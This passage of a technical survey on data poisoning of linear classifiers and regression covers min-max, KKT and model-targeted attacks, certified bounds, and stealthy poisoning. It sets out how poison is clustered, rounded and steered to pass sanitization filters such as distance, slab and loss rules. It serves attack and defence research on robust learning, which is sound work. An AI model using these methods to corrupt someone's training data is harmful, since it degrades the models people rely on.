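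### Warm starts

Updating the model together with the poison warm-starts each round of training from the parameters left by the previous one. If training has a single minimum, as in the one-feature regression, the starting point does not affect the final model. But when several models fit the data equally well, a warm-started model can retain effects of poison that the attacker has since removed.

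The two-feature regression shows how this can mislead an attacker. Suppose the attacker first tries point B, which moves θ₂ to −3, and then replaces it with point A. Training on A does not change θ₂, so the attacker's model still has θ₂ = −3 and has an outer loss of 6.48. A victim who starts from zero and trains only on the final data ends with θ₂ = 0 and an outer loss of 1.98, so the attacker has optimized against a model that the final poison alone could not produce.

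Penalty methods can produce the same error even without a warm start. Mehra and Hamm note that their penalty method solves the optimistic version of the problem, which lets the attacker choose among models that fit the data equally well.

Lu and colleagues tested an attack without warm starts on MNIST. They changed the learner's update to

θ ← θ₀ − β∇J(D ∪ P, θ),

where θ₀ are the parameters trained on clean data. They then retrained the victim from scratch, as before.

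| Learner | Drop with warm starts | Drop without warm starts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 points | 2.41 points |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 points | 1.27 points |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 points | 0.80 points |

Warm starts thus produced the stronger attack in all three cases. But the alternative update applies only one gradient step to θ₀, no matter how often the learner repeats it, so the model never fully adapts to the poison. This incomplete training, rather than the lack of a warm start, may explain the weaker results. Other results from Lu and colleagues support this. When they kept warm starts but reduced the learner's steps per attacker step from 20 to 1, the drop for the three-layer network fell from 1.50 to 1.01 points.

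The study also compares two ways of making poison, but it does not compare the attacker's own model with the retrained victim. The reported drops include any weakening caused by retraining but do not measure it separately. An attacker can reduce the problem by periodically restarting the model from new random parameters, as MetaPoison does, or by training a new network for every update, as the REPLAY attack does. Both options give up some of the computational savings of warm starts.

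## Min-max attacks built to pass data sanitization

Most of the attacks described so far ignore the possibility that the defender filters the training data. Koh and colleagues tested existing attacks against common anomaly detectors, and none got past them. An attacker who expects a filter has to search only among points that would pass it, which slows an already slow search. The min-max attack replaces the nested problem with a convex one that is manageable for linear classifiers even with this restriction. The same calculation gives the defender an approximate upper bound on the damage any attack could do.

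### Five sanitization rules

A sanitization rule scores every training point and removes those with the highest scores. Koh and colleagues studied five rules, setting each to remove 5% of each class. The points that score below the threshold form the feasible set. In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two classes, and μ_y is the mean of the class matching a point's label.

| Rule | Score of a point x with label y | Points that pass |
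|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre (L2) | ‖x − μ_y‖ | A ball around the class centre |
| Slab | The size of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) | A slice between two parallel planes |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the unfiltered data | For a linear model, everything on one side of a plane |
| Singular value (SVD) | Length of the part of x outside the main directions of the data | A tube around those directions |
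| Nearest neighbour (k-NN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | Anything close to five other points |

The slab rule measures a point's distance from its class centre only along the direction that separates the two classes. Suppose the positive class is centred at (2, 0) and the negative class at (−2, 0). A positive point at (2, 10) is 10 units from its class centre, so the distance rule may remove it, but its slab score is zero. A positive point at (−1, 0) is only 3 units from its centre, but it is shifted towards the negative class, so the slab rule is more likely to remove it.

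The defender fits its rules to the clean and poisoned data together, which gives the attacker two ways past them. The loss, singular-value and nearest-neighbour rules are sensitive to small groups of points, so an attacker can pass them by placing the poison close together. Five or more poisoned points in one spot are near neighbours of each other, however far they are from the clean data. The distance and slab rules use class averages, which a few per cent of poison hardly moves, so the attacker can treat these rules as fixed constraints on where the poison may go.

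### From a nested problem to a convex one

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derived the relaxation. Let C(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the n clean training points, and let ℓ(θ, z) be its loss on a point z. The attacker adds εn points from the feasible set F and wants the trained model θ\* to have a high test loss.

The first step approximates the test loss with C(θ\*), the loss on the clean training data. This requires enough training data and regularization for the model to do about as well on new data as on the data it was trained on.

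The second step adds the loss on the poison. Losses are never negative, so

C(θ\*) ≤ C(θ\*) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ\*, z), with the sum over the poisoned points.

This bound always holds, but it is tight only if the trained model fits the poison well.

The third step assumes that the rule removes no clean points that matter. The right-hand side is then exactly what the learner minimizes, so attacker and learner have the same objective, and the worst case is

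M = max over P in F, min over θ, of C(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, z).

The fourth step exchanges the maximum and the minimum. Letting the attacker move second can only help the attacker, so the exchange gives an upper bound on M. It also makes the attacker's choice easy. For a fixed θ, the best poison puts every point wherever the loss is highest, and the problem becomes

minimize U(θ) = C(θ) + ε · max over z in F of ℓ(θ, z).

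If ℓ is convex in θ, so is U, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds for any F, even a set of separate points.

In the regression example, let u range from 1 to 2 and v from −2 to 2, and add up the losses instead of averaging them. For any slope between 0 and 1, the feasible point with the highest loss is (2, −2), so

U(θ) = 2.5(θ − 1)² + 2(θ + 1)².

The minimum is 4.44, at θ = 1/9, so no feasible point can raise the clean loss above 4.44. The true maximum is 1.98, and the difference is the poisoned point's own loss of 2.47, which the second step added.

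### One algorithm for the attack and the certificate

To minimize U, Steinhardt and colleagues repeat two steps εn times. They find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, then update the model by gradient descent on the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that point. Each model θ produced this way gives a valid upper bound U(θ), and the lowest of these bounds is the certificate. The εn points they find form the attack.

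In the regression example, starting from the clean slope of 1 with a step size of 0.1 gives bounds of 8, 4.48 and 4.44, and the worst point is (2, −2) each time.

The certificate can exceed the training loss that the attack achieves by at most the average regret, a standard quantity in online learning. In each round, the current model has a combined loss of U(θ), so the average over all rounds is at least as high as the certificate. The training loss after the attack is the average loss that the best fixed model would have had on the same sequence of points. The average regret is the difference between these two averages, and many algorithms make it shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

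The guarantee applies to training loss on the clean and poisoned data combined. An attack can be nearly optimal by that measure and still do little harm, as with the point (0, −5) earlier.

The worst point is easy to find for an SVM because the hinge loss is highest where the margin y(θ·x) is lowest. In each round, the attacker minimizes this linear function of x over the points in both the ball and the slab, once for each class. The same method works for other sanitization rules if the attacker can find the worst point that passes them.

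### Certified and achieved errors

Steinhardt and colleagues first considered an unrealistic "oracle" defender that applies the distance and slab rules using the true class centres, which poison cannot move. They then considered a defender that computes the centres from the poisoned data, as a real defender would have to. The table shows results for an SVM with 30% poison. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate.

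| Data | Clean error | Certified limit, true centres | Highest error reached, true centres | Error reached, poisoned centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 1 and 7 | 1% | 7% | 4% or less | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | 10% | 4% or less | 22% |

With the true centres, the certificates are close enough to the achieved errors to be informative. On both datasets, the attack's training loss matched the upper bound, as the theory predicts. Label flips and gradient ascent on the poisoned points did less damage, and gradient ascent seemed to get stuck at local optima. (Mei and Zhu had stated that their SVM attack problem was convex, which would rule this out, but they told Steinhardt and colleagues that the statement was incorrect.)

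Text was much easier to attack. On the IMDB film-review data, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even when the defence used the true class centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features. For example, if 10,000 features each vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical clean point is 10 units from its class centre. A distance rule must accept such points, so it also accepts a poisoned point placed 10 units, or 100 standard deviations, from the centre in the most harmful direction.

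For the IMDB and Enron spam data, the certified upper bounds were far above the errors that the attacks achieved. Part of the gap arises because a real attack must use whole-number word counts, a constraint the bound ignores. A defender can't tell from a loose bound whether the data is vulnerable, so the evidence of vulnerability in these two cases comes from the attacks.

### When the poison moves the rule

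The last column of the table shows how much the certificates depend on a fixed rule. The distance rule is fairly stable. If it removes points more than r from the centre, and the attacker adds a fraction ε of poison at one spot, the poison pulls the centre toward it and can sit up to (1 + ε)r from the original centre, which is 1.03r for 3% poison and 1.3r for 30%. The slab rule is easier to subvert because the poison can rotate the line between the two centres. With 30% poison on MNIST, the attacker rotated the slab far enough to place points well beyond the centre of the opposite class.

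The guarantee linking attack and certificate also fails, because the average of two feasible attacks may no longer be feasible. For a two-class SVM, Steinhardt and colleagues show that the worst attack needs poison at no more than four distinct locations. They repeatedly choose at random how much of the poison goes to each location, then solve for the locations.

With poisoning budgets of up to 5%, the highest training loss found on MNIST was 0.12, so that dataset is reasonably safe against small budgets even when the defender has to estimate the centres. The later experiments used at most 3% poison, and at that level refitting the rule during the attack raised the error by only a few points.

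### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues strengthened the attack in several ways. The first was to place all the poison in a few spots, which evades the three sensitive rules. For two-class SVMs and logistic regression, the two-point theorem behind the influence attack shows that this concentration does not limit which models the attacker can produce.

The proof for the SVM uses the fact that the gradients of the clean points, the poisoned points and the penalty sum to zero at the trained parameters. Two sets of poison with the same total gradient therefore produce the same model. A poisoned point inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary, contributes the gradient −yx, and a point beyond the margin contributes nothing. The attacker can therefore drop the points beyond the margin and replace the rest of each class with copies of their average. For example, positive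 points at (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4) become three copies of (2, 2), and the total gradient is (−6, −6) either way. The average is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and it stays within the margin because the margin is a linear function of x. Points exactly on the margin can contribute part of a gradient, which is why the theorem allows fractional copies.

In logistic regression, a point's gradient shrinks as the model classifies it more confidently, so the attacker needs a weighted average of the original attack's points. Koh and colleagues prove that this never requires more copies of the averaged points than there were points in the original attack. For an SVM with k classes, k(k − 1) distinct points are enough, or 90 for the ten digits.

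The attacker can add a little noise to each copy to get around a defender who deletes duplicates. The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set, but the real one changes when the poisoned points move. Koh and colleagues expect that change to favour the attacker, since clustered points tend to look more normal.

### Heuristic target models

The basic min-max attack can work poorly at small budgets. It selects points with high training loss, but the learner may fit the clean data and leave the poison's loss high. The poison then does little damage and is easy to find with the loss rule.

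Koh and colleagues fix this with a target model, which they call decoy parameters. It should have high test error but low loss on the clean training data, since a small amount of poison cannot push the learner towards a model that fits the clean data badly. They generate candidates in four steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Select test points on which its loss is above some threshold, and flip their labels.
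3. Add several copies of the flipped points to the clean data.
4. Train again, and use the result as the target.

The second model minimizes the loss on the clean and flipped points together. Its clean loss can therefore exceed the original model's by at most the original model's loss on the flipped points. That amount is small if there are few flipped points and the original model already leaned towards the wrong label on them. (The description of the experiments sets the threshold on the loss after flipping, which would select different points.)

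Varying the threshold and the number of copies gave 99 candidates for Enron. Koh and colleagues discarded any candidate that had both lower test error and higher training loss than another, which left 48. For IMDB they kept 18. They then ran the attack on every remaining candidate and kept the best result.

The improved min-max attack accepts a poisoned point only if its loss under the target model is at most 0.25. It still searches for points with high loss under the current model, so the poison pulls the learner towards the target. If the learner reaches the target, the poison has low loss and passes the loss rule. In the regression example, with a target of θ = 1/9 and a loss limit of 3, the attack rejects the harmless point (0, −5), which has a loss of 12.5 under the target, and keeps (2, −2), which has a loss of 2.47.

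On Enron, this constraint accounted for most of the increase in error. Under the loss rule, the basic min-max attack reached only 10.0% error even with the other improvements, while the version with target models exceeded 23%.

### Rounding word counts

On text, the min-max attack rounds fractional word counts at random, as the influence attack does, so that 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This preserves the average but pushes the point away from its class centre. For example, if a document has 1,000 words with a count of 0.03 each, its count vector has a length of about 0.95. After rounding, about 30 of the words have a count of 1 and the vector's length is about 5.5, which may be enough to fail the distance rule.

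The 2017 attack allowed for rounding with a stricter distance limit, which left the attacker fewer points to choose from. Koh and colleagues instead limit the expected squared distance after rounding. Plotted against the original count, the expected square of the rounded count is a series of straight lines joining the squares of the whole numbers, so linear constraints can express it. Solutions under these constraints also tend to have nearly whole counts before rounding. The attack uses two or three copies of each rounded document to keep the poison concentrated.

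### Three attacks against five rules

Koh and colleagues tested the min-max attack alongside the influence attack, which follows the hypergradient, and the KKT attack, which solves directly for poison that makes a target model optimal. For each attack, they ran the five sanitization rules separately and reported the lowest of the five errors, so a high error means that no single rule stopped the attack. The learner was a linear SVM, and the poison budget was 3%.

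| Attack | Enron error | Time to reach 17% on Enron | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | – | 11.9% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The min-max attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever rule the defender used. The higher figure given earlier for the influence attack on Enron, more than 20%, comes from a version that refitted the feasible set at every step. The gap between the KKT and min-max attacks on Enron is about 12 of the 1,035 test emails, and random rounding adds some noise, so these results don't establish which attack is stronger, though the difference in speed is much clearer.

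The distance rule was essential to the defender because it limits how far a poisoned point can go. The slab rule lowered the error by a few percentage points, as did the loss rule on Enron. The singular-value and nearest-neighbour rules added nothing, because concentrated poison passes them easily.

The attacks did less damage on the image datasets. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 8% and hardly changed it on the digits 1 and 7, as the 2017 certificates had suggested. The classifier for all ten MNIST digits was more vulnerable. The min-max attack, which itself chooses the labels of the poisoned points, raised its error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the distance rule and to 13.7% against the loss rule.

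### The defenders' replies

One objection to these results is that the attacker knows too much. It sees all the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, which it also uses to select the target model. The errors in the table are therefore somewhat higher than an attacker without the test set could expect. Koh and colleagues tested a smaller gap in the attacker's knowledge by changing the learner after making the poison. When the learner used logistic loss, or made only one pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent, all three attacks still worked against four of the rules. The loss rule reduced the damage significantly, because it depends on the learned model, which the attacker failed to predict. A defender can therefore benefit from keeping the learner's details private, though an attacker can compensate by choosing poison with a lower loss under the target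 model.

Koh and colleagues doubt that better anomaly detection would be enough. Even a detector with a perfect model of the clean data would have to accept unusual but genuine points, and an attacker can supply too many such points. The researchers think a small set of trusted data would help more, but they don't know how much a defender would need.

The learner is also vulnerable because the hinge loss has no upper limit, which lets a few points outweigh many. If the learner could minimize the number of training errors directly, the trained model would make at most εn more errors on the clean data than the best clean model, because the best clean model makes at most εn errors on the poison. With 3% poison, the training error would rise by at most 3 percentage points, compared with an increase of about 21 points in test error on Enron. However, minimizing the number of errors is computationally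 hard, and smoother losses with an upper limit are nonconvex, so an attacker could try to steer training into a bad local minimum.

Koh and colleagues put the most hope in robust estimators, which are learning algorithms with a proven limit on the effect of poisoned data. One example is Sever, the gradient filter that Lu and colleagues tested against neural network attacks. The proofs rely on assumptions about the clean data, and Koh and colleagues had not yet tried to attack a robust estimator.

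Computing the certificate requires clean data, which a defender under attack does not have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences on known datasets before deployment. For that purpose it is better than testing a list of attacks, because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. It does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and its assumptions need checking on each dataset. One assumption is that the sanitization rule leaves the clean data essentially unchanged, which is doubtful in illustrations of the 2017 attacks, where the thresholds removed 30% of the clean data.

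### Detectability in the attacker's objective

The attacks above treat sanitization as a hard constraint, so the attacker needs to know roughly which rules to expect. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, from January 2026, instead adds detectability to the outer objective as a penalty. The attacker's problem is

maximize αL(V, θ\*) − (1 − α)R(P),

where R is the risk of detection and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about damage compared with stealth.

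R is the product of two losses on the poison. One comes from the clean model shifted up by σ, the typical size of its errors, and the other from the clean model shifted down by σ. For a single point at a vertical distance r from the clean line, this works out to

R = ¼(r² − σ²)².

The risk is zero at a distance of σ, where many clean points also lie, and rises steeply beyond it. With σ = 1 in the regression example, the point (2, −2) lies 4 units below the line and has a risk of 56.25. The point (2, 1) has no risk, but adding it lowers the slope only to 0.78, for an outer loss of 0.12. Adding more copies increases the loss, but the slope never falls below 0.5 and the outer loss never exceeds 0.63. A stealthy attacker therefore needs more poison and can do only limited damage.

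The two parts of the objective can differ greatly in scale. Without correction, the poison switches from obvious outliers to harmless inliers as soon as α drops below 1. The attack therefore divides each part by a reference value, which makes the transition gradual. It finds the poison by unrolling.

The experiments used four regression datasets, on loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use, with up to 45% of the training data replaced by poisoned points. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence. The defences were TRIM, which repeatedly trains on the points with the lowest loss; Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors; and Sever. When the attacker prioritised stealth (α = 0.1), most of these defences gave a higher test error than no defence at all. Even when the attacker disregarded stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15%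 of the data was poisoned. Results for small neural networks were similar.

The comparison puts the older methods, TRIM and Sever, at a disadvantage. Because the poisoning budgets went up to 45%, both methods had to discard 40% of the data at every budget. At small budgets, most of the discarded points must have been clean. A defender who expected 5% poison would discard far less. The results are stronger evidence that these methods depend on a good estimate of the amount of poison than that they are useless.

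The proposed defence, BayesClean, does not need that guess. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts both a value and a range for each response, and removes points that fall too far outside the range. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data increases the model's uncertainty and widens the range, so the filter is more lenient when the fitted line is less reliable. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at small budgets and better than most of them once poison exceeded roughly 20–30% of the data. DUTI, the debugging method that relies on trusted items, also did well, except on house prices.

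BayesClean also discards a lot of clean data. In the experiments, it kept only points within half a standard deviation of the prediction. That range would contain just 38% of the clean points if it were symmetric and the errors followed a normal distribution, but the inequality printed in the algorithm compares absolute values, so the actual range is not symmetric. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to BayesClean. An attacker who knew the defence could place poison inside the predicted range, as the attacks on the five sanitization rules place it inside their feasible sets.

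## Steering a convex model to a chosen target, with guarantees

The min-max attack uses a target model only to decide which poisoned points to accept. An attacker can also aim directly at the target, which splits the bilevel problem into two steps. The attacker first chooses bad parameters θ̄, then looks for poisoned points that make θ̄ the training optimum. The second step does not involve the outer loss. For some convex learners, the attacker can prove that the model will approach the target and can calculate a lower bound on the number of poisoned points any attack would need to reach it.

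### Matching the clean gradient

The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues takes the target parameters θ̄ as given and solves the second step. For training to end at θ̄, the gradients of the clean points, the poisoned points and any penalty must sum to zero there. The clean-data and penalty gradients add up to a constant vector g, which the attacker computes once. The attacker then needs poisoned points whose gradients at θ̄ sum to −g. Finding them requires no retraining or Hessian.

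In the regression example, take θ̄ = 0 as the target and let the attacker use any point with u and v between −2 and 2. The clean gradient at the target is 5(0 − 1) = −5. A poisoned point has the gradient u(uθ − v), which is −uv at θ = 0. Two copies of (2, −1.25) contribute 2.5 each and cancel the clean gradient, so training returns a slope of exactly 0. A single point can contribute at most 4, from (2, −2), and training then returns a slope of 1/9.

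When an exact match is impossible, the attack makes the total gradient as short as it can. For a two-class linear classifier, the two-point theorem lets the attacker use copies of one positive point x₊ and one negative point x₋, so the problem is

minimize ‖g + ε₊∇ℓ(θ̄, x₊, +1) + ε₋∇ℓ(θ̄, x₋, −1)‖²,

where ε₊ and ε₋ divide the poison budget between the classes.

The hinge loss has gradient −yx at any point not beyond the margin, so the expression becomes ‖g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖². With ε₊ and ε₋ fixed, this is convex because it is the squared length of a linear function of the two points. The constraint that keeps each point from lying beyond the margin is linear, so if the feasible set is also convex, a standard solver finds the global optimum. Koh and colleagues try seven ways of splitting the budget between the classes and keep the one that gives the highest test error.

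This argument fails for the logistic loss because x appears twice in its gradient, −yx/(1 + exp(yθ̄·x)). With one feature, a target of θ̄ = 1 and a positive poisoned example at x, the size of the gradient is 0.27 at x = 1, peaks at about 0.28 near x = 1.28, and falls to 0.24 at x = 2 and 0.03 at x = 5. The problem is therefore nonconvex, and a search that starts far out begins where the objective is almost flat.

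Like the gradient penalty, the attack is also weak in flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.01, a leftover gradient of 0.1 could leave the trained model 10 units from the target.

### Adding one point at a time

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks*, instead compare the losses of the two models. Given a target, their attack repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison chosen so far.
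2. Find the feasible point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison.

The attacker can stop after a fixed number of points, when accuracy is low enough, or when the largest loss gap falls below a threshold. The KKT attack requires the number of points to be set in advance and must be rerun if that number changes.

The gap found in step 2 is the loss-based distance from the current model θ to the target:

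Δ(θ, θ̄) = max over z in F of ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ̄, z).

If Δ is small, the current model fits no feasible point much worse than the target does. Δ depends on the order of the models, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. In the regression example, Δ(1, 0) is 6, attained at (2, −2), while Δ(0, 1) is 2, attained at (2, 2).

Subtracting the target's loss also rules out the harmless points at u = 0 that the basic min-max attack can pick. Every model has the same loss on such a point, so its gap is zero.

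The table follows the attack on the regression example with a target slope of 0.

| Points added | Latest point | Slope | Loss-based distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | (2, −2) | 0.111 | 0.47 |
| 2 | (2, −2) | −0.231 | 1.03 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 0.059 | 0.24 |
| 4 | (2, −2) | −0.143 | 0.61 |
| 5 | (2, 2) | 0.040 | 0.16 |

The attack always picks a point at a corner of the feasible set, so it overshoots the target and then corrects. The slope approaches zero but never reaches it, although adding two copies of (2, −1.25) would have made it zero immediately.

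For an SVM, step 2 is easy to solve exactly. Each hinge loss is either zero or linear, so the gap is made of a few linear pieces, and a convex solver can search each one. For logistic regression, the gap is not concave, and Suya and colleagues search for its maximum by gradient steps from random starting points. They note that a similar convergence guarantee holds if each search reaches at least a fixed fraction of the true maximum.

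Retraining after every point is slow, but adding two copies of each point roughly halved the running time on MNIST 1–7 and reduced the attack's success by at most 0.7%.

### Why the model approaches the target

The proof treats poisoning as online learning. In each round, a learner picks a model, then receives a loss function and incurs the model's loss under that function. The follow-the-leader strategy picks the model with the lowest total loss over all earlier rounds.

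Suya and colleagues use the clean training objective as the loss for the first round. In each later round, the loss is the newest poisoned point's loss plus one point's share of the regularization penalty. With these losses, follow-the-leader produces exactly the models that the attack gets by retraining.

Let α(T) be the learner's total regret, relative to the best fixed model, after T poisoned points. The target is itself a fixed model, so the learner's total loss can exceed the target's by at most α(T). In each poisoning round, the learner's loss exceeds the target's by the loss-based distance, because the attacker chose the point with the largest gap. In the opening round, the clean model θ_c has a lower loss than the target. Leaving the penalty aside for the later rounds, this gives

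sum of the T distances ≤ α(T) + J(D, θ̄) − J(D, θ_c).

The smallest distance cannot exceed the average, so at least one of the T models satisfies

Δ(θ, θ̄) ≤ [α(T) + J(D, θ̄) − J(D, θ_c)]/(γT).

The constant γ in the convergence theorem, which is at most 1, corrects for the penalty. For an SVM with unrestricted inputs and the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², γ is at least 1 − λ‖θ̄‖², so the guarantee can weaken as the target's parameters grow. The target must also be attainable, meaning that training on some set of feasible points would return it.

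If regret grows more slowly than T, the bound shrinks to zero. The bound also implies that a target with low loss on the clean data is easier to approach. But the proof covers only the closest model found so far, which may not be the latest. In the table, the model after four points is further from the target than the model after three, so an attacker should keep the best set of points and discard any added later.

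### Two convergence rates

The abstract of *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks* gives a distance proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of poisoning points, while a remark after the theorem gives (log T)/T. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and about 0.0009.

The faster rate applies to the loss-based distance. It requires a strongly convex training objective and a bound G on the norm of the loss gradient at every feasible point. If the strong convexity constant is scaled to 1, the regret of follow-the-leader is at most (G²/2)(1 + log T), and dividing by T gives the log T/T rate. SVMs and logistic regression with a squared penalty meet these conditions if their inputs are bounded.

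The abstract does not specify a distance or state its assumptions. In the proof, √T appears only as a rate at which regret can grow while the distance still shrinks to zero. Regret of order √T would give a loss-based distance of order 1/√T. It is also the usual guarantee in online learning for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, although plain follow-the-leader does not always achieve it. The slower 1/√T rate is therefore probably a weaker general result, and log T/T is the rate Suya and colleagues prove for their attack.

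Neither rate directly limits the distance between the models' parameters. For the hinge loss, Suya and colleagues show that if the absolute values of each model's parameters sum to at most r, and the feasible set is large enough, the absolute differences between the two models' parameters sum to at most r times the loss-based distance.

The constants can also be large. The gradient of the hinge loss has the same norm as the input, and an image of 784 white pixels has a norm of 28, so G² is 784. The theorem guarantees that the attack will eventually approach the target, but a realistic budget may run out before it gets close.

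### The fewest points that could work

The same loss gap limits how few points any attack can use to reach the target exactly. Suppose a rival model θ fits the clean data better than the target does. Training will return the target only if the poison makes up the difference, and each poisoned point can favour the target over the rival by at most Δ(θ, θ̄). Without a penalty, the number of poisoned points must therefore be at least

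[J(D, θ̄) − J(D, θ)]/Δ(θ, θ̄)

for every rival θ. The full theorem adds the penalty to both parts of the fraction, and the best bound comes from the rival that makes the fraction largest.

In the regression example with a target of 0, a rival slope θ between 0 and 1 gives the bound

(5 − 2.5θ)/(4 + 2θ).

The clean model, θ = 1, gives a lower bound of only 0.42 poisoned points. The model after one poisoned point, θ = 1/9, gives 1.12, so any attack needs at least two points. As θ approaches 0, the bound rises to 1.25, which is the clean gradient, 5, divided by the most that one point can contribute, 4. The two copies of (2, −1.25) show that two points are enough.

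The bound depends on the feasible set. If v had no limit, the single point (1, −5) would reach the target. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows more generally that an attacker with unrestricted data can reach any target in least-squares regression with an arbitrarily small budget.

In logistic regression, by contrast, no poisoned point can push the parameters outward along their own direction with a force of more than about 0.28, the peak in the earlier one-feature example, even when inputs are unrestricted. If the clean data pulls a target's parameters inward with an average force of 0.028, the attacker must add at least 10% as many poisoned points as there are clean points.

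### Results on Adult, MNIST and Dogfish

Suya and colleagues compared their attack with the KKT attack, using the same target models for both. On MNIST 1–7 and on Dogfish, the dogs and fish data from earlier sections, the targets had overall error rates of roughly 5% to 30%. On Adult, a set of census records labelled by income, each target instead misclassified all the low-income people in one cluster. To choose these clusters, the researchers grouped the records into 20 and picked three in which the clean model classified every low-income person correctly.

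The table shows the results for a linear SVM. The brackets give the number of poisoned points as a percentage of the clean training set's size. Accuracy is measured on the attacked group for Adult and on the whole test set for the other datasets. The clean models were 98.9% accurate on MNIST 1–7 and 98.5% accurate on Dogfish.

| Data and target | Points added | Lower bound | Accuracy, KKT attack | Accuracy, point-by-point attack |
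|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first group | 1,866 (12%) | 1,667 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| Adult, second group | 2,097 (13%) | 1,831 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult, third group | 2,163 (14%) | 1,863 | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 (13%) | 874 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 (2%) | 15 | 90.3% | 89.8% |
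| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 (5%) | 45 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 (9%) | 83 | 71.8% | 71.7% |

The point-by-point attack did much better than the KKT attack on Adult, and the two were about equal on the other datasets. The comparison slightly favours the point-by-point attack, because it ran until it came close enough to the target and the KKT attack then received the same number of points. With 60% of those points, the KKT attack reduced accuracy on the first Adult group to 14.9%, compared with 35.6% for the point-by-point attack. But the KKT attack was also erratic, reducing accuracy on that group to 1.1% with 80% of the points and doing worse with all of them.

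The loss-based distance that counted as "close enough" also varied, from 0.01 on Adult to 0.1 on MNIST 1–7 and 2.0 on Dogfish. A hinge-loss difference of 2 can separate a point on the correct edge of the margin from one on the wrong edge, so the Dogfish models could still differ from their targets on some inputs.

For logistic regression, the difference between the attacks was much larger. With the 15% error target on MNIST 1–7, the new attack reduced accuracy to 87.1% and the KKT attack to 97.1%. With the 30% error target on Dogfish, the new attack reduced accuracy to 72.5%, while the KKT attack left it at 99.5%, slightly above the clean model's accuracy. Suya and colleagues attribute the KKT attack's weaker results to its nonconvex gradient-matching problem. Their own search for the largest gap is also nonconvex, but they found it much easier to solve.

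The lower bounds apply to the models that the new attack produced, not to the original targets. On Adult, the bounds are 86–89% of the number of points used, so no attack could have produced the same models with many fewer points. On Dogfish, they are only about half the number used. Suya and colleagues calculated the bound from each intermediate model on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, and it peaked partway through the run. They infer that the bound is already tight and the attack is inefficient. That inference is weak, because the theorem allows a comparison with any model, and the attack produces only a few of them. Suya and colleagues could not calculate valid bounds for logistic regression, because the search may miss the true maximum gap.

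### The choice of target

The guarantees don't cover the choice of target. In the regression example, reaching a slope of 0 gives an outer loss of 2.5. Two copies of (2, −2), which use the same number of points, push the slope to −0.23 and raise the outer loss to 3.79. An attacker who aims for 0 and reaches it therefore does less damage than the budget allows.

The lower bound has the same limitation, because it counts the points needed to reach one particular model rather than a given level of damage. Suya and colleagues demonstrate this with a better way to generate targets. The heuristic from the min-max section always uses the clean model to choose which labels to flip. The improved version keeps updating that model, which produces targets with similar accuracy but lower loss on the clean data.

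For a 10% error target on MNIST 1–7, this change reduced the clean loss from 4,941 to 3,233 and the number of poisoned points from 5,810 to 2,432. The original target took 5,458 points in the run shown in the table. The new count is below the table's lower bound of 3,850, although the two targets have almost the same accuracy. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies only to the model reached with the original target.

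The target can also be a model produced by a cruder attack, such as label flipping. Suya and colleagues used their method to approach such models with fewer poisoning points. To reach about 5% error on MNIST 1–7, label flipping needed 6,510 points, while their method needed 1,737.

Attackers can benefit from aiming for more damage than they expect to achieve. Koh and colleagues found that aiming for an ambitious target and missing it sometimes did more damage than fully reaching a modest one. Suya and colleagues likewise found that attackers often needed fewer poisoning points to reach their desired error rate when they chose a target with a higher error rate than that and low loss on clean data.

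With a 15% error target made this way, their attack lowered an SVM's accuracy on MNIST 1–7 more than the basic min-max attack, which they ran without its constraints for evading defences. With 30% poison, accuracy fell to 84.3% under their attack and 92.9% under the min-max attack. With 5% poison, accuracy was 96.2% under their attack and 97.0% under the min-max attack.

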